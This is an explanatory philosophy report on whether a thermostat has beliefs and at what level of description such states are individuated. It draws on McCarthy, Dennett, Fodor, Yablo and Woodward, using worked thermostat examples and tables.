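# At what level are the belief-like states of simple machines individuated?

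## What does it mean to give a thermostat beliefs, and what is a level?

A thermostat senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on and off to keep the room near a chosen temperature. People readily say that it thinks the room is cold or wants the room at 20 degrees, just as they would of a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described how people predict a machine's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that we can legitimately say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, and that this belief varies less among possible thermostats than the mechanisms for measuring and representing temperature do.

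Suppose two thermostats hang in two cold rooms, one built around a metal coil and the other around a chip. They have little in common physically, yet anyone willing to attribute beliefs to them would probably say that they believe the same thing. If so, something other than their materials determines which belief each one has, and it is not obvious what.

### The machine

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter for engineers, uses a household heating system as its opening example. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the occupant adjusts the thermostat to a chosen temperature, called the set point. A controller compares the two and sends a signal that opens or closes the furnace's gas valve. The furnace heats the house, the house loses heat through its walls and roof, and the sensor measures the resulting temperature, which closes the loop.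 The box on the wall holds the sensor, the setting and the controller.

The example from here on is a thermostat with a set point of 20 °C and this rule:

- below 19 °C, the heat goes on;
- above 21 °C, the heat goes off;
- in between, the heat stays as it was.

McCarthy's thermostat follows the same rule, with a gap of one degree on either side of the set point. *Relay Control*, a teaching notebook on process control, explains that without a gap, a noisy sensor or a fast-responding heater can cause "chattering", a rapid switching on and off. It gives a typical gap for home heating of half a degree to one degree Fahrenheit on either side, so one degree Celsius is a little wider than usual.

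The gap also gives the machine a rudimentary memory. If the room starts at 16 °C with the furnace on, the furnace stays on as the room warms through 20 °C and shuts off when the air passes 21 °C. The room then cools back through 20 °C with the furnace off. So the furnace may be on or off at 20 °C, and to tell which, one has to know which way the switch last went as well as the air temperature.

Where the mechanism matters, the example is an older thermostat whose sensor is a strip of two bonded metals wound into a coil. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil winds and unwinds with the temperature, moving an electrical contact on its free end. When the air is cold enough, this contact meets a fixed one and completes the circuit to the gas valve. A small magnet holds the contacts together until the coil has moved some way, which produces the gap between the temperatures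 at which the heating switches on and off. The set-point lever turns the whole coil and so changes how far the free end must travel. The comparison between actual and desired temperature consists only of the distance between the two contacts.

### Belief, content and ascription

Philosophers use "belief" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they regard something as true, which need not involve conviction or faith. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and people seldom think about them.

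Beliefs explain action only together with desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. Neither the thought nor the want would explain her walk alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire, and the desire goes unsatisfied if the world doesn't.

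The thermostat has a crude version of both. If the sensor reads 17 when the room is at 20, the sensor is wrong. If the dial is set to 20 when the room is at 17, the room needs heating, and nothing is wrong with the dial. It is therefore natural to compare the reading to a belief and the setting to a desire, though the comparison does not yet show that the machine has either.

The content of a belief or goal is what it is about. In a report of the state, the content follows the word "that", as in "that the room is too cold" or "that there is beer in the fridge". Content alone does not identify a mental state, because different attitudes can have the same content. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galileo believes that the earth moves and Bellarmine fears that it does.

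To ascribe a belief or goal to a system is to say that the system has it. For McCarthy, we do this to express information we have about the machine, so an ascription must help distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" meets this condition because the thermostat is only sometimes in that state. Saying that it always believes in the law of gravity would not help distinguish any of these states. The phrase "belief-like state", which Dennett also uses, refers to whatever such an ascription picks out, whether or not it is a belief in the full sense.

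The remaining term, "individuate", means to specify what makes a state the state it is, and therefore when two states count as the same. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and a schoolchild in Leeds believes it today. Galileo might have put it as "la terra si muove", the child puts it in English, and no one thinks their brains match cell for cell. They still have the same belief, because they believe the same thing. Someone who individuates beliefs by content will count one belief here, held by two people. Someone who individuates them by their carrier, meaning the sentence or brain state in which the belief is realized, will count two. These two counters can agree on every fact about Galileo and the child, because they differ only in their rules for counting.

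### What a level is

A level here is a way of describing a system that uses its own vocabulary and leaves out some of the detail. Computers are the clearest cases, and McCarthy describes several. A transistor's electric fields and chemistry give it its properties as a circuit element. Engineers combine transistors into logical elements (ANDs, ORs and NOTs) and use those to build a machine that obeys a set of basic instructions. Someone writing a compiler, which translates a higher-level language into those instructions, can ignore the logical elements, and someone writing in the higher-level language can ignore the instructions too.

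The number of states a thermostat has depends on the level at which we describe it. The coil bends continuously, so a description of its exact shape allows for indefinitely many states. An engineer who cares only about the switching rule needs four: cold with the heat on, in the band with the heat on, in the band with the heat off, and hot with the heat off (leaving aside the instant of switching). Someone who cares only about what the machine "thinks" of the room needs just three: too cold, too hot, and all right.

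The shortest list of beliefs does not fully determine what the thermostat does. If we know only that it believes the room is all right, we still cannot tell whether the furnace is burning. In McCarthy's computer examples, by contrast, the higher level is complete, so we can work out what a program will do without looking at the circuits beneath it. He points out that this stops being true when people ascribe mental structure to humans, or goals to a society, because the higher-level description then leaves some of the behaviour open.

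Talk of levels can also mean, more strongly, that the world itself is layered. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, Christian List (2022) offers a framework meant to cover both notions and asks how far, if at all, levels of explanation correspond to layers of reality. The weaker notion is enough to state the problem about thermostats. Two machines can be alike at one level and different at another, so we need to know which level determines whether their beliefs are the same.

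### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett gave the field its standard vocabulary for describing one object in several ways. He distinguished three "stances", or strategies of prediction, and illustrated them with a chess-playing computer. They apply just as well to the thermostat. Suppose the room is at 20 °C with the heat off, and someone opens a window and the air cools to 18 °C. Each stance offers a way to predict what the furnace will do.

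When we take the physical stance, we predict what the thermostat will do from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. The coil cools, its metals contract by different amounts, the free end moves until the contacts meet, current flows, the valve opens and the gas lights. This method is laborious, but in principle it works for everything, including broken machines. If dirt on the contacts blocks the current, we would use the physical stance to predict that the furnace will stay cold.

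From the design stance, one ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will do what it is designed to do. If a thermostat is set to 20 and built to switch one degree either side, one can predict that the heat will come on when the air is at 18, without considering the coil. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring after a glance at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. Such predictions fail if the machine malfunctions, so predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do requires going back to physics.

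The intentional stance also leaves out the design. In Dennett's description, we treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. When the room is too cold, the thermostat ought to believe that it is, because it is in a position to register the temperature. It ought to want the room to be near 20, because its purpose is to keep it there. Turning on the furnace would further that goal, so we predict that the thermostat will turn it on.

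This prediction can fail in another way, because it assumes the thermostat is well designed. A badly made thermostat with a gap of five degrees would leave the heat off at 16, when any sensible agent who wanted 20 would already have turned it on. Even with the ordinary gap, if the heat is off at 19.5, our thermostat leaves it off, while an agent who wanted exactly 20 would turn it on. The prediction is correct only if we ascribe a looser goal, that the room should be about 20 degrees.

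Dennett says the same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance toward a chess computer as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Similarly, a tenant can take the intentional stance toward a thermostat, a heating engineer the design stance and an electrician the physical stance. So the stances, which are ways of predicting, do not by themselves settle what individuates a belief. A person can use all three and still wonder what two thermostats must share in order to believe the same thing.

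### Why so simple a machine, and what the answers might be

McCarthy admits that engineers can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but he says its simplicity makes it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves. When two people disagree about what a friend believes, one of them may be missing a fact, such as a remark the friend made last week or something about the friend's brain. We already know all about a thermostat's parts, wiring and switching rule, so any remaining disagreement about its beliefs has to be about the concept of belief.

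McCarthy and Dennett attribute different beliefs to the thermostat. Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants it about half a dozen, including that the boiler is on or that it is off. McCarthy gives it no opinion on whether the heat is on. Neither is mistaken about how thermostats work, and taking one apart would not settle their disagreement.

Dennett holds that the same principles apply to interpreting thermostats and people, but he also warns that understanding the inside of a simple system gives very little basis for understanding the inside of a complex one. A result about thermostats may therefore clarify what belief ascriptions mean without explaining how the workings of a brain justify them.

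The air is at 18 °C, then, and the thermostat is in the state that McCarthy would call believing that the room is too cold. There are four candidates for what makes it that state:

- (a) Its physical mechanism: the state is a particular condition of particular parts, such as this coil bent this far.
- (b) Its role inside the machine: the state is whatever responds to a low reading by turning on the heat, regardless of what it is made of.
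- (c) Its relation to the surroundings: the state is the one it is because of what the device is connected to, or has been connected to, in the world outside it.
- (d) Its place in the description that best predicts behaviour: the machine is in the state if that belief belongs to the set of beliefs and goals from which one can best predict what the machine will do.

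## What did John McCarthy claim about thermostats?

McCarthy worked on artificial intelligence and had a practical interest in belief. A program that plans trips, for example, has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know, so he wanted rules for deciding when to say that a machine knows or believes something. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he asked how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, whereas philosophers had often asked how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones.

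McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but not very useful, and he admits to defending the practice "partly as a provocation" to people who regard it as sloppy thinking. He calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine that it expresses about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair or improve it.

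Ascribing beliefs to a machine is more useful the less we know about it. A thermostat is easy to observe and simulate, but even someone who has the complete listing of a program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. If a shared computer won't run a user's job, it may be quicker to suppose that the system believes the user's quota is exhausted, and check the quota, than to trace the code.

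### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy's simplest ascription gives the thermostat three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. It also gives the thermostat a single goal, which is for the room to be OK. A thermostat that takes the room to be too cold or too hot reports this to the furnace in a message. McCarthy assigns the beliefs to the machine's states "in the obvious way". With a set point of 20 °C, this presumably means "too cold" below 19, "too hot" above 21 and "OK" in between.

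According to McCarthy, the thermostat has no opinion on the weather, on who won the battle of Waterloo, or even on whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) adds that it doesn't know it is a thermostat.

We also don't have to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". A person who can judge a room too cold can also judge soup too cold, but a thermostat can't. McCarthy says that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the machine's. We choose the language in which we state a system's beliefs, and we can state a dog's beliefs in English or French without supposing that the dog knows either.

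McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without first asking whether a machine has a mind. In 1983 he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. He argued that nobody would bother with numbers if every set had a single member, but that a theory of numbers is better when it includes the small ones. He repeated the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990), arguing against "finicky philosophers" who would reserve belief for full human minds.

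### "Greater constancy"

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy grants that assigning beliefs to one thermostat brings only a modest benefit. But he writes that, across all possible thermostats, the belief structure has "greater constancy" than the devices that measure and represent the temperature.

McCarthy is comparing one thermostat with another. His remark would be false of a single thermostat over the course of a day, because its belief changes whenever the air passes 19 or 21 degrees, while its coil remains a coil for decades. One thermostat may represent the temperature by the bend of a coil, another by a number in a chip, and a third by the height of a column of mercury. All three can have the same three possible beliefs, the same goal, and the same connection between each belief and the furnace. Philosophers usually explain such cases by multiple realization, in which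 different physical mechanisms produce the same higher-level state.

The claim is comparative, so it allows the beliefs to vary somewhat too. Thermostats have similar beliefs partly because of how we choose the class, since we wouldn't call a device a thermostat if it did nothing about cold or hot rooms. It is still a fact about the world that so many mechanisms can do this job.

McCarthy seems to have added the comparison late. An April 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* already has the three beliefs, but it lacks the sentence about constancy and two other passages from the 1979 version that compare machines. In one, McCarthy says that a difference in belief structure may be the best way to express how two programs differ. In the other, he prefers rules of ascription that cover a family of machines.

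McCarthy later gave the example of a child who says that the dog Fido thinks the bone is in the child's left hand (*Ascriptionism*, 1983). The child is surer of this than of how Fido came to think so or what he will do next, and so can keep ascribing the same belief while revising guesses about its causes and effects. In the thermostat case, by contrast, the ascription stays the same when the hardware changes.

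### Rules for judging an ascription

To make ascriptions exact, McCarthy writes B(s,p) for "when the machine is in state s, it believes the sentence p". If s is our thermostat's state at 18 °C, B(s,p) is true when p is "The room is too cold" and false when p is "The room is too hot". This report calls B a belief predicate. McCarthy calls it a first-order structural definition, "structural" because it refers to the machine's state rather than its behaviour. He distrusts purely behavioural definitions because one mental quality can keep another from showing, as when politeness stops someone from saying that he thinks you are thick-headed.

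Each belief predicate B is an ad hoc rule for a machine whose structure we know. A general definition would have to be a single predicate B(W,M,s,p) that is true when machine M, in state s and world W, believes p, for any machine, state and world. McCarthy doesn't see how to give such a definition and thinks it impossible.

McCarthy proposes a second-order definition, β(W,M,B), which means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. It is second-order because it applies to a predicate, B, and so is used to assess a whole scheme for ascribing beliefs. A scheme is good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. It may ascribe false beliefs, and should do so if the machine's sensor is faulty.

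To get from whole schemes back to single beliefs, McCarthy counts only what the good schemes agree on:

M believes p in state s if and only if, for every B such that β(W,M,B), B(s,p) is true.

McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A code-breaker guesses a cipher that turns the text into a plausible message, without proving that no other cipher would. In practice, two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short. McCarthy expects belief to work the same way, because he thinks we would otherwise notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say our acquaintances believe. But a thermostat is so simple that, as with a very short cryptogram, more than one set of beliefs may fit its behavior.

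### How the thermostat does on the criteria

McCarthy lists conditions that a good B should meet and deliberately leaves them vague. He checks the thermostat against them quickly, and a more careful check reveals some difficulties.

A system's beliefs should include the sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. If the thermostat believes the room is too cold, an obvious consequence is that the room is not too hot. McCarthy's predicate omits this consequence because it covers only three sentences. He could reply that the language he chose for this machine has no word for "not", or that very few consequences count as "sufficiently" obvious for a machine that does no reasoning.

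Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way, through inference, communication or observation, and not too rapidly. The thermostat's beliefs change through observation, but they may change too rapidly. If the air wavers around 19 °C, the belief will flip back and forth between "too cold" and "OK", even though the gap in the switching rule keeps the furnace from turning on and off each time.

McCarthy wants the beliefs to be as consistent as possible, and says that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent "because all the beliefs are independent of one another". This is an odd reason, since a room can't be both too cold and too hot. A better reason is that the predicate never assigns the thermostat more than one belief at a time.

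The next condition is that a machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The more of its behaviour a belief predicate explains in this way, the better. A thermostat calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold and its goal is for the room to be OK. The explanation is weaker in the middle of the range, where the belief that the room is OK doesn't determine whether the furnace is burning.

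McCarthy holds that a machine's assertions should count among its beliefs, unless we have reason to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. He says the thermostat communicates only commands, which he sets aside. Yet he has also said it tells the furnace the room is too cold, which is an assertion. A closed circuit can be read as either a command or an assertion.

The last item on the list is economy, which means that we should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for the machine's outputs and changes of state. If B₂ ascribes everything B₁ does and more, but B₁ explains everything B₂ explains, we should prefer B₁. Under this rule, stones have no beliefs. The rule also gives McCarthy a reason to deny that the thermostat has an opinion about whether the heat is on, because the switching rule doesn't use one.

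He adds that a predicate that applies to a family of machines is better than one that applies to a single machine. The constancy claim matters here because the three beliefs add little to what a single thermostat's wiring already explains, but no one wiring diagram covers all thermostats.

As McCarthy defines it, though, B can't easily cover a family of thermostats. The state s is the shape of a metal coil in one thermostat and a pattern of electric charge in another, and a rule that assigns beliefs to coil shapes doesn't apply to patterns of charge. To cover both, we first need a common description of their states, such as "reading below the lower limit". McCarthy doesn't explain how to choose this description, although the constancy claim depends on it.

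### Belief in an approximate theory

McCarthy's other proposal concerns how precise a definition of belief can be. Suppose that a detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and an approximate theory T′ describes it by a state s′. He writes atp(s,T′) for "T′ applies when the world is in state s", and corr(s,s′) for "s′ corresponds to s". The two theories are related as follows:

- ∀s (atp(s,T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s,s′)): whenever the approximate theory applies, it has a state that corresponds to the detailed one.
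- ∀s ∀s′ (corr(s,s′) ⊃ f(s) = f′(s′)): certain quantities have the same value in both theories.

T′ may also contain quantities that correspond to nothing in T. Such a quantity has meaning only within T′, and we can't define it more precisely than T′ allows. McCarthy thinks many mental concepts are like this.

In our example, T is the physics of the coil and magnet, and T′ is the theory that ascribes three beliefs and a goal. As the magnet pulls the contact across the last millimetre, T gives the contact's exact position, but T′ isn't fine enough to settle whether the thermostat already believes that the room is too cold. The belief may still be useful. McCarthy (2000) points out in *Concepts of Logical AI* that nobody can say exactly which rock and ice make up Mount Everest, yet it is quite definite that people first climbed it in 1953.

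Approximate theories also help us judge statements about what would have happened. We might explain why a furnace is burning by saying that if the thermostat had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned the heat off. To judge this, we must change the belief and leave everything else the same. McCarthy illustrates this with a quantity u = f(x,y,z), where f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. If all three variables are 1, then within the theory it is true that u would be 5 if x were 2. Outside the theory, someone could object that changing x would have changed y as well. Similarly, to give a real thermostat a different belief, we would have to warm the air or turn the dial, and either might have other effects, whereas within T′ we can change the belief by itself.

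If belief belongs to T′, then T′ is also the natural place to decide whether two machines believe the same thing. McCarthy doesn't say this explicitly, but it fits the constancy claim and his later writing. In *Ascriptionism* he says that we should regard belief as an ascription rather than an intrinsic property, and that nobody, child or adult, uses an "if and only if" definition of it. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), he holds that we have sufficient reason to ascribe a mental quality if it accounts for behaviour to a sufficient degree.

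In *Ascriptionism*, however, McCarthy recommends that we study the central cases of belief and stop worrying about its boundaries. This advice is in tension with his use of the thermostat, which he had called "a simple limiting case" earlier the same year.

### Bad sensors, stuck valves and cut wires

Mental terms are more useful when a heating system goes wrong. If the room is at 23 °C and the furnace is still burning, the sensor may be reading 17 with the dial set to 20, or it may be reading correctly with the dial set to 26. In both cases, the simple predicate says that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. McCarthy therefore offers a slightly richer predicate that distinguishes a bad sensor from a badly set dial by ascribing one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

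McCarthy says it isn't clear which predicate is better, but that anyone concerned with errors in the thermometer would ascribe beliefs about the temperature itself. So the number of beliefs a thermostat has depends partly on what we want to find out. Beliefs about the temperature itself probably vary more between thermostats, since one device may register tenths of a degree and another only whole degrees. The constancy claim is therefore safest for the coarse beliefs.

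McCarthy's next example was the heating system in his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another kept the central reservoir hot by switching the furnace on and off. One day it was too hot upstairs. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the flow but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each explanation implied a place to look for the fault, either a sensor or a valve.

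The system couldn't shut off the water, but McCarthy sees no reason to say that it knew it couldn't. It couldn't register, report or work around the failure. The family worked around it by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together.

In an August 1983 draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagines a climate controller that learns each family member's preferences and finds a compromise among whoever is in the room. Such a system would be harder to discuss without mental terms than a simple thermostat. Someone who is too hot might suppose it has mistaken them for Grandpa or forgotten what they like, and even a child could test these ideas without technical documentation.

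McCarthy's last case is a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would like to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. He justifies this by arguing that we may think of the object as a broken temperature control system, and not only as a collection of parts. The belief then survives even though it can no longer affect the room. Anyone who defines the belief by what the thermostat actually makes the furnace do must either disagree with him or appeal to what it would do if someone reconnected the wires.

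### Which state is the belief that the room is OK?

The third belief, "OK", is hard to locate in the older thermostat with a coil because it doesn't correspond to a position of the switch. The switch has only two positions and may be in either at 20 °C, and McCarthy's predicate gives "OK" in both cases.

The belief that the temperature is OK might correspond to a condition of the coil, which registers 20 degrees just as well as it registers 17. We can label the range between the two limits "OK", but no other part of the machine responds when the coil enters that range.

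McCarthy may have had a slightly different machine in mind, a thermostat that sends one message when the room is too cold, another when it is too hot, and apparently nothing in between. The furnace then has to store the last message, and the belief that the room is "OK" corresponds to the thermostat sending no message. So that belief has an obvious physical counterpart in this design but not in the other, although both keep the room within the same limits.

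There are at least three ways to assign beliefs to the machine with the two-position switch:

| State | Three beliefs | Two beliefs, none in between | Two beliefs, by switch position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C, heat on | too cold | too cold | too cold |
| 19–21 °C, heat on | OK | none | too cold |
| 19–21 °C, heat off | OK | none | too hot |
| Above 21 °C, heat off | too hot | too hot | too hot |

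McCarthy's rule of economy favours the second scheme over the first. The second ascribes every belief the first does except "OK", and it explains the thermostat's messages equally well, since a machine with no belief about the room has nothing to report. McCarthy himself eventually dropped "OK". He gave the usual three beliefs when the philosopher John Searle, who thought the idea absurd, asked him what his thermostat believed. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of the exchange. But in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) allows a simple thermostat only the beliefs that the room is too hot and that it is too cold. He doesn't mention or explain the change.

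The third scheme predicts the furnace's behavior best, because the belief it ascribes always matches the state of the switch. It also doesn't ascribe a new belief every time the air temperature wavers around 19 °C. But it implies that a thermostat in a room at exactly 20 °C believes something false, and that a thermostat never believes the room is OK.

McCarthy's criteria don't clearly show whether the second or third scheme is better. If we count all three schemes as reasonably good, his rule for single beliefs lets us ascribe only the beliefs that all three include. Between 19 and 21 °C they have no belief in common, so we can't ascribe the belief that the room is OK. At 18 °C all three include the belief that the room is too cold, so we can ascribe that one.

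## Why can the belief stay the same when the sensor is replaced?

Suppose an electrician replaces a thermostat's metal coil with an electronic sensor. The sensor works on a different physical principle, but the family still says that the thermostat thinks the room is too cold, and on the same occasions as before. McCarthy pointed to this constancy, but explaining it requires a way to describe the states of different devices in common terms, which he left out.

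### Three sensors with the same limits

Imagine three thermostats that all follow the rule used so far, with limits of 19 and 21 °C.

The first contains a straight strip of two bonded metals, whose free end moves 0.1 mm for each degree. At 19 °C the end is 0.1 mm to the cold side of where it sits at 20 °C, and at 21 °C it is 0.1 mm to the warm side.

The second contains a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes steeply with temperature. This one has a resistance of 10 kΩ at 25 °C, which falls as it warms:

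R = 10 kΩ × exp[3950 × (1/T − 1/298.15)]

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). At 19 °C, the exponent is about 0.272 and R is about 13.1 kΩ. At 21 °C, R is about 12.0 kΩ.

The third has a digital sensor that reports a whole number, with 16 counts to the degree. It gives 304 at 19 °C and 336 at 21 °C.

| Belief | End of the strip | Thermistor | Digital sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
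| too cold | more than 0.1 mm to the cold side | above 13.1 kΩ | below 304 |
| OK | within 0.1 mm either way | 12.0 to 13.1 kΩ | 304 to 336 |
| too hot | more than 0.1 mm to the warm side | below 12.0 kΩ | above 336 |

In a room at 18 °C, the end of the strip is 0.2 mm to the cold side, the thermistor has a resistance of 13.8 kΩ and the digital sensor outputs a count of 288. All three belong in the top row, although they don't all change in the same direction. As the room cools, the resistance rises and the count falls.

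Ascribing a belief therefore takes two steps. First, a rule specific to each device sorts its physical states into three groups: those below the lower limit, those between the limits, and those above the upper limit. Then a single belief predicate, the same for every device, assigns a belief to each group. McCarthy's B(s,p) combines the two steps. Replacing the sensor changes the sorting rule but not the belief predicate.

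A thermistor resistance of 13.1 kΩ matters only because a designer built the rest of the circuit to switch there. The resistance passes through that value as smoothly as through any other. We group 13.8 kΩ with 15 kΩ, and not with 12.9 kΩ, because the thermostat responds the same way to the first two and differently to the third.

### Multiple realization

Philosophers were arguing about such cases, with brains instead of thermostats, a decade before McCarthy's paper. In the 1950s some had proposed that sensations are brain processes, as water is H₂O. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on multiple realizability credits Hilary Putnam (1967) with the first argument that different physical states can realize the same mental state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem to get hungry, but mammals have a cortex and reptiles don't, so hungry animals probably don't all share one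 kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that critics of the identity theory needed only one counterexample, because the theory was meant to cover every mental state.

The same entry describes a more radical possibility, that one system could realize the same mental state in different ways at different times. The thermostat with the replacement sensor is a modest example.

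Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to the other sciences above physics. He opposed the view that every kind in such a science must correspond, by a law of nature, to a kind in physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. If it is true, it covers monetary exchanges in general, whether people pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of them all would be a long list of unrelated items, and physics has no law about that list.

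So for a higher-level state S, Fodor allows a list of physical states where his opponents wanted just one:

Sx ⇔ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

x is in state S exactly when it is in P₁, or P₂, or some other state on the list. If S is the belief that the room is too cold, P₁ might be the strip's end lying more than 0.1 mm to the cold side, P₂ a resistance above 13.1 kΩ, and P₃ a count below 304. The list is open-ended, since someone may build a thermostat around a mechanism nobody has thought of yet. Fodor cites Putnam's point that equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything".

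A thermostat that believes the room is too cold turns on the heat. This generalization holds for all three sensors, although each works through a different physical process with its own laws. The strip touches a contact and completes the circuit itself. The thermistor changes a voltage until a comparing circuit trips a relay. The digital sensor passes its count to a program, which compares it with 304.

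Fodor thinks we would need higher-level sciences even if we could see every physical particle, because things that differ physically can still obey the same generalization. An engineer who opened all three thermostats and traced every current would still need the coarser state to say what the thermostats have in common.

### "The heat came on because…"

Suppose the family comes home to a room at 18 °C and switches the heating on at the mains, and the furnace lights. If their thermostat is the one with the strip, they could say that the heat came on because the thermostat believed the room was too cold, or because the end of the strip was 0.2 mm to the cold side.

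The explanation in millimetres may look like the real one because, given the wiring, the position of the strip already guarantees that the furnace will light. The belief seems to contribute nothing further. Stephen Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, calls the principle behind this worry the exclusion principle: if other factors guarantee an outcome, anything distinct from them is causally irrelevant to it.

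His answer relies on examples about pigeons. In the version that *Proportionality* (2021) retells, a trainer has taught a pigeon named Sophie to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its redness did nothing. If anything, its redness is the better cause to cite, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

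Yablo's general principle is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than necessary. In his terms, x "screens off" y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause must screen off any more specific state that includes it, as scarlet includes red, and must not be screened off by any less specific state that it includes.

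The thermostat's belief that the room is too cold passes both tests. If the thermostat had held that belief with the strip at 0.3 mm, the furnace would still have lit, so the belief screens off the strip's exact position, which is too specific. The state of not taking the room to be too hot is too weak, because the thermostat could have been in that state at 20 °C, and the furnace would have stayed off.

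The explanation in millimetres can still be true. Yablo states proportionality as a condition on causing, but James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, thinks the claim that scarlet caused the peck is true but omits that other reds would also have produced one. This milder view fits the thermostat better. The strip's position did make the furnace light, and the explanation misleads only if it suggests that 0.3 mm would have made a difference. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that requiring causes to be proportional is a mistake and can't rescue higher-level causes from exclusion. Woodward's view avoids this objection because he doesn't require proportionality, but uses it to choose between causal claims that are already true.

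Woodward adds the notion of conditional irrelevance. Detailed facts Y are irrelevant to an effect E, given coarser facts X, if three things hold:

- Changing X can change E.
- Changing Y can change E.
- Once we hold X fixed, no further change in Y makes any difference to E.

The strip's position meets this definition. Moving the strip's end from 0.2 mm on the cold side to 0.2 mm on the warm side turns the heat off. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.3 mm on the cold side leaves the belief unchanged and the heat on. The definition is stronger than multiple realization because it requires every physical state that goes with the belief to have the same effect. Multiple realization requires only that some different physical states produce the same coarse state.

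However, Woodward concludes only that the coarse explanation is no worse than a complete detailed one. A list of every strip position and what the furnace does at each would be long, but we would learn as much about that furnace from it as from the belief. The belief has a clearer advantage once there are several thermostats, as McCarthy thought, because a list of strip positions doesn't apply to a thermostat that uses a thermistor.

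Whether a detail matters also depends on what we want to explain. If the furnace warms the room by two degrees an hour and switches off at 21 °C, it will run for an hour and a half when the room starts at 18 °C and for three hours when it starts at 15 °C. The belief is the same in both cases, so it explains why the heat came on but not how long it stayed on.

Between the limits, only some of the mechanism's details matter. Moving the strip by a hundredth of a millimetre at 20 °C has no effect, but the switch's last movement still makes a difference. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for this kind of partial independence between levels.

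If a coarser description of a cause is sometimes better, one could object that we should use an even coarser one than the belief, and say that the heat came on because the thermostat believed the room was too cold, or someone pressed a manual override, or a mouse bridged the wires. Laura Franklin-Hall raised this objection with a pigeon that also pecks when someone tickles its chin. Woodward replies that an experimenter can tickle the pigeon without changing the target, and can block one cause while leaving the other in place, so grouping them loses information. The same is true of the override and the thermostat's belief. But 0.2 mm and 0.3 mm are two values of a single quantity, and the strip can't be at both at once, so grouping them loses no information about whether the furnace lights.

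### Is the sameness only in the description?

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization seems common partly because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. If we described both at the same level of detail, they would match much more neatly. Hunger, for example, may be the same in humans and octopuses if we look at their general behaviour, but different if we look at the particular things each does (Nikolinakos 2020).

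The thermostats are open to this objection, because the contrast between one belief and many mechanisms shrinks if we describe the mechanisms more coarsely or the beliefs more finely. All three thermostats have the same mechanism in the coarse sense that each contains something that varies steadily with temperature and a way of comparing it with two limits. Their beliefs may also differ in detail. The digital sensor distinguishes steps of a sixteenth of a degree, so we could say that one thermostat believes it is 18 °C and another that it is 18.0625 °C.

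Part of the reply is that it isn't clear what a coarse description of a mechanism would be. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* notes that we can describe vision more finely as colour vision, and then as trichromatic vision, but raises the question of what the corresponding steps would be for brain cells. For the thermostats, "something that varies with temperature and a way of comparing it with two limits" describes what the parts do, not what they are. This is already how a defender of multiple realization would describe the shared state.

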